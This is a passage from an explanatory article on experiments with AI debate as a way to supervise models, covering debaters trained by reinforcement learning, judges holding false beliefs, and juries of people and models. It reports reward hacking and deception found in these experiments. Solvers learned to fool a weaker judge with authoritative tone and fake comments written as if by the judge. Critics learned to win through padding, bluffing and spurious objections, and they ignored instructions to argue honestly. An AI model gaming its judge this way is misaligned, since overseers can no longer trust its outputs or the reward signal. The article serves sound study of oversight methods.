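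Julian Michael, who worked on the NYU experiments, commented that the setup sounded more like a grader with extra scaffolding than adversarial debate. The team agreed that its debates weren't adversarial. Michael also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate. Measured by plain accuracy, debate's gains over consultancy were smaller but still significant, at about 11 points for Gemini and Claude and 8 for the larger Qwen pair on code.

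In these experiments, neither rhetoric nor refutation had much effect after the critic's opening statement, which limits what the results can show about the prediction. The judge mainly benefited from hearing a better-informed critic's opinion and one reason for it. That reason could refute the proposer's solution, as in the tree problem, but answering it rarely changed the verdict.

Nobody trained these debaters to win, and a critic that can share a win by agreeing has less incentive to mislead. A judge that relies this much on the critic would be vulnerable if training made the critic more persuasive but not more accurate. Rebuttals might also matter more during training than they did here, because a debater has less to gain from opening with a false claim if a reply will follow.

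## Debaters trained to win by reinforcement learning

The critics' prediction was about training that changes the debater, whereas best-of-N selection leaves it unchanged. Researchers have tested such training since 2023, using reinforcement learning (RL) or close substitutes. They began with stories hidden from the judge and then used mathematics problems that the judge could read in full.

### Training on hidden stories

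Anthropic reported the first attempt in a 2023 update by Ansh Radhakrishnan. Two copies of a model based on Anthropic's Claude 2 argued for opposing answers to QuALITY questions. Models in Anthropic's earlier experiments had failed to engage with their opponents, so Radhakrishnan had each debater write a single argument without seeing the other's. The more strongly the judge model favoured one answer, the larger the reward for the winning argument and the larger the penalty for the losing one.

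Later versions of the debater beat earlier ones. Judge accuracy also rose, from 73.1% to 77.7%, but Radhakrishnan was training the judge on the correct answers at the same time. Any given version of the judge was about as accurate with stronger debaters as with weaker ones. The gain therefore seems to have come from training the judge, while training the debaters to win had no clear effect on accuracy. Radhakrishnan suspected that the models of the time were too weak to show an effect.

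*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, a 2024 paper by Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael of NYU, did find an effect. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the researchers trained to imitate human verdicts from earlier QuALITY debates and consultancies and then kept fixed. Without this training, GPT-4-Turbo agreed too readily, siding with a lone consultant 72% of the time when the consultant was right only half the time.

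The debaters were trained with direct preference optimization, a simpler substitute for standard RL. In each practice debate, one debater wrote two versions of its first speech and then two follow-ups to each version, which produced four complete debates. A speech's score was the judge's average confidence in that debater's answer across the debates containing the speech, regardless of whether the answer was correct. Training then made the debater more likely to produce the higher-scoring speech in each pair.

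The trained debater won 82.5% of its debates against the version it started from, and judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Consultants trained in the same way went from convincing the judge 36% of the time to about half the time, but the judge's verdicts became no more accurate.

Training affected debaters and consultants differently. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before. The trained consultants seem to have quoted less, and 98% of what they quoted in a second speech repeated the first. The researchers then tested both with a second judge, GPT-4o. The debaters' win rates with the two judges correlated almost perfectly (0.98), so their persuasiveness carried over to a judge they hadn't trained against. The consultants' win rates correlated much less (0.51), so some of the persuasiveness they gained in training probably depended on quirks of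 the original judge, which is called judge hacking.

This is evidence against version (b) of the prediction, that optimizing debaters to win lowers judge accuracy. But the training was fairly light, and the conditions favoured the truth because the debaters could quote a text the judge couldn't see and were otherwise far less capable than the judge. Refutation also seems to have mattered little. Across all stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% after double consultancies, in which neither advocate sees the other's case. The judge was also as accurate after debates cut to a single turn as after full ones.

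In a talk that October, Michael pointed out a larger gap. The NYU result was a more accurate supervisor, but debate is meant to train models whose own answers are more accurate. Measuring that requires debaters that write their own answers.

### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

In the 2026 experiments of Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, the debaters wrote their own answers. One model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both solver and critic. The two roles shared the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and each supplied about half of every batch of training examples. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model whose weights stayed fixed. This setup imitates a future in which developers use one generation of AI to supervise the training of the next.

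The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard contest for high-school students. The judge could solve 66.7% of the problems kept out of training by itself. The solver began slightly below that level and soon passed it. Both debaters reasoned in private before writing a response. The judge read only the responses and had to decide whether the solver's final answer was correct. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure results.

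The researchers compared debate with two other ways of training the solver. In one, a form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the solver trained on the verdicts of an AI judge that read the solution without hearing from a critic. In the other, an answer key replaced the judge, giving a rough upper limit on what training on a judge's verdicts could achieve.

### How to recognize judge hacking

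A rising reward is ambiguous. The solver may be getting better at mathematics, or it may be getting better at winning approval for wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues therefore tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\text{MCC}=(a-b)\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{q\,(1-q)}}$$

Here *a* is the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts, and *b* is the share of incorrect solutions that it accepts. *p* is the share of all solutions that are correct, and *q* is the share of all solutions that the judge accepts. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. The researchers count a falling score during training as judge hacking.

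The next table shows three situations, using invented figures for 100 solutions. The solver's reward is the share of its solutions that the judge accepts.

| | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Solver's reward | Correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 54 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 62% | 0.71 |
| The solver has learned to fool the judge | 49 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 89% | 0.29 |
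| The critic has learned to fool the judge | 6 of 60 | 2 of 40 | 8% | 0.09 |

In the second row, the reward has risen by 27 points while the solver has become worse at mathematics. A developer without an answer key would see only the reward and might conclude that training was going well. The third row shows that a critic can also hack the judge. The reward then falls instead of rising, but the correlation still falls.

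### What the critic changed

Without a critic, training followed the pattern of the second row. The solver's reward kept rising. Its accuracy rose at first, peaked and then declined, and the judge's correlation with the truth fell steadily. The solver learned to adopt an authoritative tone, to declare some problems flawed, and to add comments written as if by the judge or another participant. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such impersonation. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

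Version (c) of the prediction is that models learn to hack the judge before they learn to give true answers. In these runs, the solver improved at mathematics first, and hacking later overtook that improvement. But the judge's verdicts were already becoming less reliable while the solver was still improving, so the two stages overlapped.

With a critic, the judge's correlation with the truth stayed stable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy levelled off instead of declining. The solver still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but the researchers didn't see the other tricks late in training.

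| What set the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
| The judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| An answer key | 77.3% |

Training on the correct answers scored 4.7 points higher than training on the judge's verdicts alone, and debate made up 2.1 of those points, or about 45%. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was really higher than the peak from verdicts alone. They acknowledge that this is overconfident, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The figures also come from only three runs without a critic, four with one, and one with the correct answers.

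The size of the peak matters less than what happened after it. The researchers used the correct answers to find the peak in each run. A developer without those answers can't do this and may train well past the peak. Without a critic, the extra training would produce a worse solver that the judge rates more highly. It did little harm in the runs with a critic, at least for as long as they lasted.

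Debate was slower to reach its peak. Only about half of the training examples improved the solver's first answer, and the researchers had to cut the learning rate, the size of each training step, to a quarter of its value to keep the two roles stable. They also tried two simpler remedies, which failed. Showing the judge two solutions side by side led to faster hacking, and making the solver write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and eventually made the hacking worse.

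### When the critic hacks the judge

These results depended on limiting how much the critic could write. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic's objections kept getting longer because the judge tended to favour length, and the critic was soon winning on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues reported that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. They had allowed the critic unlimited private reasoning in all these runs, so the problem was only the length of its visible output. They limited that output to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with each extra word.

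Kenton and colleagues conclude that judge hacking is "probably the default result from training with debate" unless developers restrict the players. This is a large concession to the critics from the team with the strongest positive result. The team's summary also suggests that enough optimization against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit its flaws unless something prevents it. Irving had described the same danger with his Go program. The team hopes debate can prevent this, although debate itself first needed a restriction.

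The critic still argued dishonestly under the word limit. It learned to point out steps that the solver had actually skipped, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems. With a limit of 150 words, it began using bold type and emphatic language, and it occasionally dominated the game, though the solver's accuracy didn't fall. The critic often conceded that a solution was right early in training but rarely did so by the end.

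After training, the critic behaved in the same adversarial way under two different sets of instructions. One told it to be an honest broker, to confirm correct solutions and never to mislead the judge. The other told it to present the strongest evidence it could find against the solution. The instructions made no difference because training rewarded the critic only when the judge voted against the solver.

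The researchers also told the solver to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower, but training on the reward raised it to about the same peak as before. Evidently it was easier to win by solving the problem than by defending a wrong answer. As Kenton and colleagues say, this is a mild test of misalignment, because a bad instruction is easier to unlearn than a bad goal acquired in training.

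Whether the critic's behaviour matters depends on what debate is for. After training, developers would keep only the solver's first response and discard the critic. The DeepMind team compares the critic to a defence attorney who argues the client's case whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, it is acceptable for the critic to lie if the pressure improves the solver's answers. In the original proposal, however, Irving and colleagues hoped that both debaters would end up telling the truth.

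The 150-word limit that blocks padding can also block a valid objection, because a subtle error in a long proof may take more words than that to explain. The limit also addresses only one known weakness of one judge. A critic that wins almost every time is easy to notice even without an answer key, but one that exploits an unknown bias to win slightly more often than it should would be much harder to spot.

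Part of the difficulty may lie with the judge. In a separate experiment, the researchers used the correct answers to reward the critic. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when it had to convince the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or because the judge tended to stick with its initial verdict. This is a problem for the honesty assumption, which requires that it be easier to convince the judge of true objections than of false ones.

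### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

To test how much the judge's ability mattered, Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge. They switched off its private reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems alone. A solver trained without a critic hacked this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the hacking, and letting the solver reply to the critic slowed it further. With both the critic and the reply, the solver came close to the accuracy it had reached with the normal judge and a critic but no reply.

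The rebuttal gave no advantage with the normal judge. Elasky and colleagues had found that, with untrained debaters, speeches after the critic's opening rarely changed a verdict. Here, such speeches helped a judge that was performing poorly, in a game where the critic had learned to exploit having the last word.

The transcripts are less encouraging than the accuracy figures. Against the weakened judge, the critic mainly bluffed, misquoting the solution and claiming that the solver had misread the problem. The solver responded with emphatic formatting and accusations against the critic. The judge still focused more on the mathematics than it had without the rebuttal. Similar rhetoric from both debaters may partly cancel out, which would explain how a less honest exchange could produce better verdicts, but the researchers didn't test this.

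### Does the critic need training?

Kenton and colleagues also tried pairing the solver with critics that didn't learn. In preliminary runs this worked no better than having no critic, so they concluded that the solver and critic have to train together. Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies ways to supervise AI, got nearly the opposite result in 2026 using best-of-N selection on both sides of the debate, a method that takes less compute.

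For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some versions, 20 rebuttals to each critique. This took more than 52,000 model calls and cost about $500 per question. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, gave the probability that each solution was correct after reading the arguments. The researchers could then imitate different amounts of optimization without generating anything new:

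1. For each solution, they worked out which critiques a critic would choose if it picked the most damaging of *m* random draws.
2. They averaged the judge's scores over those choices, which gave the solution a value under attack.
3. They worked out which solutions a solver would choose if it picked the highest-valued of *n* random draws.
4. They used the correct answers to measure how often the chosen solution was right.

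If a solution ranks *r*-th from the bottom among 50, the probability that the best of *n* draws selects it is

$$\left(\frac{r}{50}\right)^n-\left(\frac{r-1}{50}\right)^n$$

The top-ranked solution has a 2% chance of being selected with one draw and an 18% chance with ten. Increasing *n* or *m* therefore makes whatever the judge rewards more likely, on one side of the debate at a time.

Without a critic, more selection made solutions to programming problems more convincing but less accurate. The same kind of selection raised accuracy by about 20 points on visual puzzles from ARC-AGI. Adding a critic generally raised accuracy, and on the programming problems it stopped selection from lowering accuracy. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. Optimizing the critic or the rebuttal made almost no difference on average,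 so an ordinary critic with good instructions was enough.

A follow-up analysis separated two benefits of having many critiques. Averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques makes each solution's score less noisy, and this helped a lot. Selecting the most damaging critique adds adversarial pressure, which helped very little except on the programming problems with rebuttals. If this holds up, part of the apparent benefit of an opponent comes from averaging over several critiques.

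Despite the average result, optimizing the critic did help on five of the ten programming problems, because the strongest critiques more often included a specific case on which the program failed. In one example from Arcadia Alignment, a walker starts at the centre of a network with *N* arms, each *M* points long, and moves to a random neighbour at each step. The program has to compute the average number of steps the walker takes to visit every point. The solver had guessed a formula that happened to fit the sample answer.

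In a weak critique, the critic tried the case of two arms of length 1, got 6 steps and noted that this matched the formula. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. In a stronger critique, the critic got 4 steps for the same case and said this showed the formula was wrong, and the judge's estimate dropped to zero.

The program and the winning critique are both wrong. The walker's first step takes it to one of the two tips. Let *h* be the average number of further steps it needs to reach the other tip. The walker steps back to the centre, then moves to the other tip half the time and returns to the first one the other half. So *h* = 2 + *h*/2, which gives *h* = 4, and the whole walk takes 5 steps on average. The critic persuaded the judge of the right verdict with a wrong calculation. In training, this critique would earn the same reward as a sound counterexample, and the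 critic might next make a confident miscalculation against a correct program.

The result on optimizing critics is tentative. It comes mainly from 28 questions, and the researchers say that their method can't detect small benefits. They also suggest that training the critic may help only after the solver has learned to beat an untrained critic, and that choosing the best of ten or twenty solutions may not make the solver good enough to do that.

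Selection also treats each question separately, whereas a model in training carries what it learns from one question to the next. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the data, a solver facing the judge alone still learned to win approval on new problems. Having less data hurt this skill less than it hurt the mathematical skill of a solver trained with the answer key. They suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on many different problems, while mathematical skills are more specific. A solver could then learn a trick from a few problems and use it on many others.

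### Better answers from a misled judge

At about the same time, another team trained debaters on mathematics, using a similar setup with a solver, a critic and a weaker judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver's answers became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, so judge hacking got worse during training.

A solver can improve under a judge that is getting worse, as long as right solutions still earn more than wrong ones, because the solver learns from differences in reward between its own attempts. Arcadia Alignment similarly argues that the judge's signal only has to be informative on average.

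Suppose, hypothetically, that the judge accepts 80% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones. The critic then learns to attack every solution harshly, and the judge's acceptance rates fall to 20% for right solutions and 5% for wrong ones. The judge is now a bad one, since it rejects four out of five right solutions. But a right solution is still four times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one, so training continues to favour right solutions.

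This stops working if the critic wins almost every time, because right and wrong solutions then both earn close to nothing and the solver has little left to learn from. That could be why accuracy collapsed in the DeepMind runs without a word limit. The judge's accuracy and the solver's accuracy can also support different conclusions about the prediction. In the other team's experiment, training rewarded the critic for manipulation, as predicted, even as the solver it was attacking got better at mathematics.

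### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in how hard the problems were. In the other team's experiment, the debater model could already solve most of the problems before training and was good at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so it had little to learn as a critic. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the team limited the model's private reasoning to 768 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), which left room for improvement. The problems Kenton and colleagues used were hard enough that they didn't need to weaken either role.

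Easy problems also give the critic more reason to object to right answers. A critic that objects only to wrong solutions can win at most 25% of its debates if the solver is right 75% of the time, and at most 5% if the solver is right 95% of the time. To win more, it has to get right answers rejected. This incentive grows as the solver improves, so hard problems may only delay spurious objections. Letting the critic share a win by agreeing, as Elasky and colleagues did, might weaken the incentive, but Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic.

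The studies also assign roles differently. In the NYU experiment, both debaters made the same kinds of speech, and each defended right and wrong answers equally often. If a confident tone works equally well on either side, neither side gains from it once both have learned it. In the mathematics experiments, the critic always argued that the solution was wrong, and it could tailor its attack to what the solver had already written. Any trick that works for the critic but not for the solver pushes every verdict towards judging the solution wrong. The worst judge hacking by a critic occurred in games with this lopsided design.

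The tasks also differ in the evidence a debater can offer. On QuALITY, a debater could become more persuasive by finding better quotations, and the NYU debaters did. In mathematics, the judge already has the whole problem and must either check the critic's objection or accept it on trust.

Stronger models can make better use of an opponent, but they can presumably also find better tricks. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models with only 1 billion parameters on a more complicated form of debate. The models fell into useless strategies, which may reflect their size more than the method. The amount of training matters as much. If Kenton and colleagues had stopped training early, they would have seen a solver with no critic improve and might have missed the hacking. The NYU debaters had only two rounds of training, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model,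 so their good behaviour doesn't show what much longer training would have produced.

All the trained debaters discussed here argued about questions with known answers. Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics for that reason, although they want to use debate on tasks that have no answer key. They expect a judge to find plausible or flattering arguments harder to resist on such tasks, because the judge can check less. They suggest testing this by training small models under a weak judge and using a much stronger AI, kept out of the training, in place of an answer key.

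## Judges who start with a false belief

Judges in the story experiments had no opinion about the story before the debate. A real supervisor often has one, and a dishonest debater whose answer fits that opinion has less persuading to do. Two studies asked people for their answers before and after a debate, which shows whether debate corrects mistaken judges, unsettles correct ones, or both. Neither study optimized its debaters to win, so the results are evidence about the honesty assumption but don't test version (b) of the prediction.

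### Finding people who are wrong

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19 because many people have strong views on it. The researchers screened 650 people and recruited 34 whose general views matched the scientific consensus (the "mainstream" group) and 34 sceptics. The 121 claims came from a dataset whose makers had checked each one against journal articles. Someone who rightly believes that masks work could still misjudge a typical claim, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks do.

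Each judge first called a claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The judge then went through three rounds of either debate or consultancy with GPT-4o. Judges could ask questions, and the AIs could cite reference sources. After quality checks, 448 debates and 448 consultancies remained.

Judges' general views poorly predicted whether they were wrong about a particular claim. Before the debates, sceptics were right 62% of the time and mainstream judges 64%, so comparing the two groups mostly does not compare mistaken judges with correct ones.

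Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found judges whose general beliefs misled them. The researchers picked ten technologies that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and exascale computers. For each one, they wrote a true and a false general statement, then ten pairs of specific statements, each with a true one that fit the true general statement and a false one that fit the false general statement. For instance, someone who thinks that no aircraft has ever reliably flown faster than sound will tend to believe that the United States only funded research into supersonic travel in the 1970s and then gave up. In fact, it banned supersonic passenger flights, and the ban hurt an existing market. Before they read anything, people in the main debate group who held the false general belief were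 right about the specific statements only 20% of the time.

The study kept responses from 507 people, each of whom saw a single debate or consultancy. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each had three turns of up to 100 words and didn't know what the judge believed. The debaters had no text to quote from, unlike in the story experiments. In the supersonic debate, one side wrote that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, and the other wrote that "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who had never heard of Concorde had to decide which debater to believe.

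### Debate mostly leaves correct judges alone

In the COVID-19 study, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. In the technology study, it rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The table below also shows how often judges changed their minds in each direction, calculated from the published figures. The third column gives the share of initially correct judgements that ended up wrong, and the last column gives the share of initially wrong ones that ended up right.

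| Judges and protocol | Accuracy before and after | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, mainstream: debate | 64% → 71% | 13% | 43% |
| COVID-19, mainstream: consultancy | 63% → 56% | 36% | 42% |
| COVID-19, sceptical: debate | 62% → 69% | 17% | 46% |
| COVID-19, sceptical: consultancy | 59% → 64% | 25% | 49% |
| Technologies: debate | 41% → 58% | 11% | 35% |
| Technologies: consultancy | 51% → 49% | 44% | 41% |

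Debate corrected mistaken judges, but no more often than consultancy did. Its advantage came almost entirely from judges who started out right and stayed right. In consultancy, a lone adviser moves judges towards whatever answer it argues for, which helps mistaken judges when the adviser is right and misleads correct ones when it is wrong. Adding an opponent seems to prevent much of this harm while still helping mistaken judges.

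In 140 of the COVID-19 sessions, a consultant argued for a wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one. Only 49% of these judges still had the right answer at the end. Mainstream judges did worse (39.5%) than sceptics (60.9%), perhaps because sceptics were warier of an authoritative-sounding adviser. Across all sessions, consultants won 63% of the time when they argued for the wrong answer and 84% when they argued for the right one.

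Consultancy also made judges more confident when they had no reason to be. Mainstream judges who were wrong before and after a consultancy gained 20 points of confidence, compared with 10 after a debate. In the technology study, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 in consultancy, although accuracy didn't improve. Rahman and colleagues scored judges' confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates, slightly better than that baseline, and 0.335 after consultancies, considerably worse.

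Mainstream judges' final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy, while sceptics' was 4.7 points higher. The sceptics' gain was not significant, and neither was the difference between the groups (p = 0.13), so these results do not establish that debate works better on people with mainstream views. In the later conference version of the paper, Rahman and colleagues added human judgements of claims about climate change and reported that debate beat consultancy by 4% to 10% across the two subjects.

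Two AI models classified the debaters' persuasion strategies in the COVID-19 study. They found that debaters used conflicting evidence in about two thirds of the debates but hardly ever appealed to empathy or tried to build rapport. The study therefore provides little evidence about debaters that deliberately target a judge's biases. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examined such debaters.

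### How far 57.6% is from reliable

After a debate, the technology judges still picked the false statement more than 40% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. This is a truth advantage of about 53 of the rating points introduced earlier. The 88% accuracy that people reached in the experiment by Khan and colleagues is an advantage of about 346 points.

Even the claim that these judges did better than chance is uncertain based on this group alone. Of its 92 people, 53 (58%) ended up right, with a margin of error from roughly 47% to 68%. The improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but some of it may be luck. The debate group started ten points below the consultancy group, and a group that guesses badly by chance the first time will tend to do better the second time without any help.

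Two more groups in the study also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone. Across all three groups, 324 people in total, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, as 58 people changed from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong. A split this uneven would very rarely happen by chance, so debate probably did improve accuracy, by around ten percentage points.

The average doesn't show that people who held the false general belief stayed below 50% accuracy under every protocol that Carro and colleagues tried. They improved a lot in the main debate group, from 20.0% to 44.4%, but their best figure under any protocol was 48%. A debater trained on their verdicts would be rewarded slightly more for defending the false statement than the true one. Training could therefore reward dishonesty on such questions, even though debate moved these judges in the right direction.

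Judges' confidence helped somewhat in identifying correct verdicts. Carro and colleagues pooled the main debate group with the people who went on to a group discussion, and found that 61.3% of all verdicts were correct, rising to 74.0% among those given with at least 75% confidence. About a quarter of these confident verdicts were still wrong, compared with only 6% at the same cut-off in the story debates of Khan and colleagues.

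The researchers also tested whether people had changed their general belief or just their answer to one question. After the supersonic debate, for example, a judge might have to say whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy on these related questions was 58.4%, almost the same as on the debated questions and higher than the 50.6% on questions people answered before the debate. With 89 people, this was not significantly better than chance, but it is a hint that the corrections carried over.

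No expert checked the technology statements, and a few are debatable. For example, the dataset lists as true the claim that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, but whether that is true depends on what counts as an organ. Some people scored as mistaken may have had a defensible view.

### Trusting the AI is a prior belief too

Judges also start with beliefs about the AI itself, such as that it is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, showed 106 freelancers GPT-4's answers to questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. After researching the questions online, the freelancers were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Half of them got guidance from the same model on what to look up, which did not give them an overall advantage.

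A smaller experiment by the same team resembled debate more closely. People chatted with GPT-3.5 Turbo about hard questions with two possible answers, and half of them also read an argument for each answer. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so people would have done about as well by accepting its answers. Recchia and colleagues caution that these one-turn exchanges provide little evidence about longer debates, in which an opponent can reply.

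### AI judges with borrowed beliefs

Developers would like AI models to do most of the judging, because people are slow and expensive. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the age, education, politics and COVID-19 views of their human participants and had it judge debates in character. It was right 77.3% of the time when the debaters didn't know its persona and 78.5% when they did, so accuracy didn't suffer even though debaters could have used that knowledge to mislead it. Without a persona it was right 69.8% of the time, almost the same as the human judges' 70.1%.

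It is unclear why someone's age or politics should help a model assess facts about a virus. The personas also didn't bring GPT-4o's verdicts on debates closer to those of the people it was imitating. It agreed with them 66% of the time with a persona and 68% without one. Two judges with accuracies of 70% and 78% who decided independently would both be right or both be wrong about 61% of the time.

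Carro and colleagues got more discouraging results. They tested each model first with no assigned belief, then with instructions to hold either the true or the false general belief about the technology. The table gives accuracy before and after the debate.

| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned the true belief | Assigned the false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
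| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 89.9% → 95.0% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |

In the first column, only GPT-5.2's gain was significant, though Claude Sonnet 4's loss came close to significance (p = 0.068). The last column is more surprising because GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards the falsehood after reading a debate in which one side argued for the truth, whereas people with false beliefs had moved towards the truth.

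I would be a mistake to read too much into this, since an assigned belief is not a real one.

Each model was instructed to answer from its assigned perspective but to revise its view if the debate gave strong reasons. A model that stuck to the falsehood may just have been following the first part of that instruction. The models also probably knew most of the facts already, as their scores without an assigned belief suggest. Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and on these questions only the human judges lacked it.

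The order of the arguments affected how small open-weight models judged. With no assigned belief, Llama 3.1 8B was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42% when it came second. For Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 68% and 27%. The arguments were the same in both orders, so this clearly supports version (a), that presentation alone can move a judge. Claude Sonnet 4, tested with assigned beliefs, showed no significant effect of order.

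### The case for a jury

Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, has argued that predictable mistakes make a judge exploitable. *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (Voudouris, 2026), which summarizes a talk, warns that debaters can steer the argument towards the judge's blind spots, and proposes a jury of several people as a remedy. A jury helps when the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but it can make matters worse when they share a bias, for the reason given earlier about voting.

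A jury makes blind spots harder to find. Suppose, to use invented figures, that there are three jurors, each with a blind spot covering 5% of claims, and the blind spots are unrelated. The liar needs a claim that fools at least two of them. The share of claims that will do is

$$3(0.05^2)(0.95)+0.05^3\approx 0.007$$

or about 0.7%. With seven jurors it is about 0.02%. A debater that tries 100 unrelated false claims during training has a 99% chance of finding one that beats a single juror, a 52% chance against three jurors and a 2% chance against seven. If the jurors all have the same blind spot, the chance stays at 99% however many of them there are.

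Carro and colleagues set out to test the idea. Voudouris develops it further in a paper with Kristin Witte and Elif Akata. That paper leaves open how much weight to give jurors' confidence, how diverse a jury should be, whether jurors should talk to each other, and whether a jury should include both people and AI models.

### Panels of people

To test voting, Carro and colleagues took people who had separately read the same debate and grouped them into 72 trios after the fact. With votes weighted by confidence, the trios were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it, the highest accuracy human judges reached under any protocol in the study.

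Most of that rise comes from the debate, not the voting. Individuals who read a debate were right about 58.6% of the time, and the trios' simple majorities were right 62.5% of the time. That is close to the roughly 63% expected if three such individuals made independent errors. Weighting votes by confidence raised the trios' accuracy to 65.3%, a difference of two trios out of 72.

The jury argument depends on unrelated errors, but the trios also show its limit. In half of them, most members held the false general belief. Weighted voting raised these trios' accuracy from 19.4% to 44.4%, but they were still wrong more often than right. The other half reached 86.1%.

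Discussion did not improve accuracy. In another part of the study, two to four people discussed the debate in a chat room for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. When one person deliberated with two AI models that argued for opposite statements, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not a significant change.

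### Panels of AI models

The AI panels had three or seven members. The researchers assigned the false belief to a bare majority of members in half of the panels and to a minority in the rest. In the like-minded panels, every member was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4. After the debate, the members exchanged arguments and answered again.

In like-minded panels of three, 25% of members in the minority changed their answer during the discussion, compared with 8% of those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, 54% of the minority gave in, and the accuracy of the group's decision fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

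Having a true belief did not protect members in the minority from changing their answer. The next table shows how often they changed it when their assigned belief was true and when it was false. The mixed panels used five different models, and each member had a different persona.

| Panel | Minority member with the true belief | Minority member with the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
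| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three mixed members | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven mixed members | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the like-minded panels, members who were right changed their minds more often than members who were wrong, even though they had been more confident. Carro and colleagues suggest that incorrect views may be more persuasive when both sides are otherwise equal, which would count against the honesty assumption. But the difference was not significant, and they also suggest that the models may have held on to the assigned falsehoods more firmly. The groups of people have shown no similar pattern, as they rarely changed their minds during discussion and did so about equally in both directions.

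Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of like-minded panels of the same size fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. This is the best evidence so far that diversity helps a jury, but the mixed panels differed from the others in both their models and their personas. Their members also adopted the assigned false beliefs less firmly, so more of them were correct before discussion began.

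Larger panels were not significantly more accurate than small ones. This is unsurprising because, by design, half of the panels of every size had a mistaken majority, and a vote mostly reproduces what the majority already thinks. The result supports Voudouris's warning that adding jurors who share a bias does not correct it.

Using different models doesn't guarantee different mistakes either. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models on deciding whether an answer was correct and formed every possible jury of three from the five best judges. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%. The paper explains this with a formula for the variance of the jury's error. If each of *K* judges errs with probability ε, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, the variance is

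$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{K}\,\bigl[1+(K-1)\rho\bigr]$$

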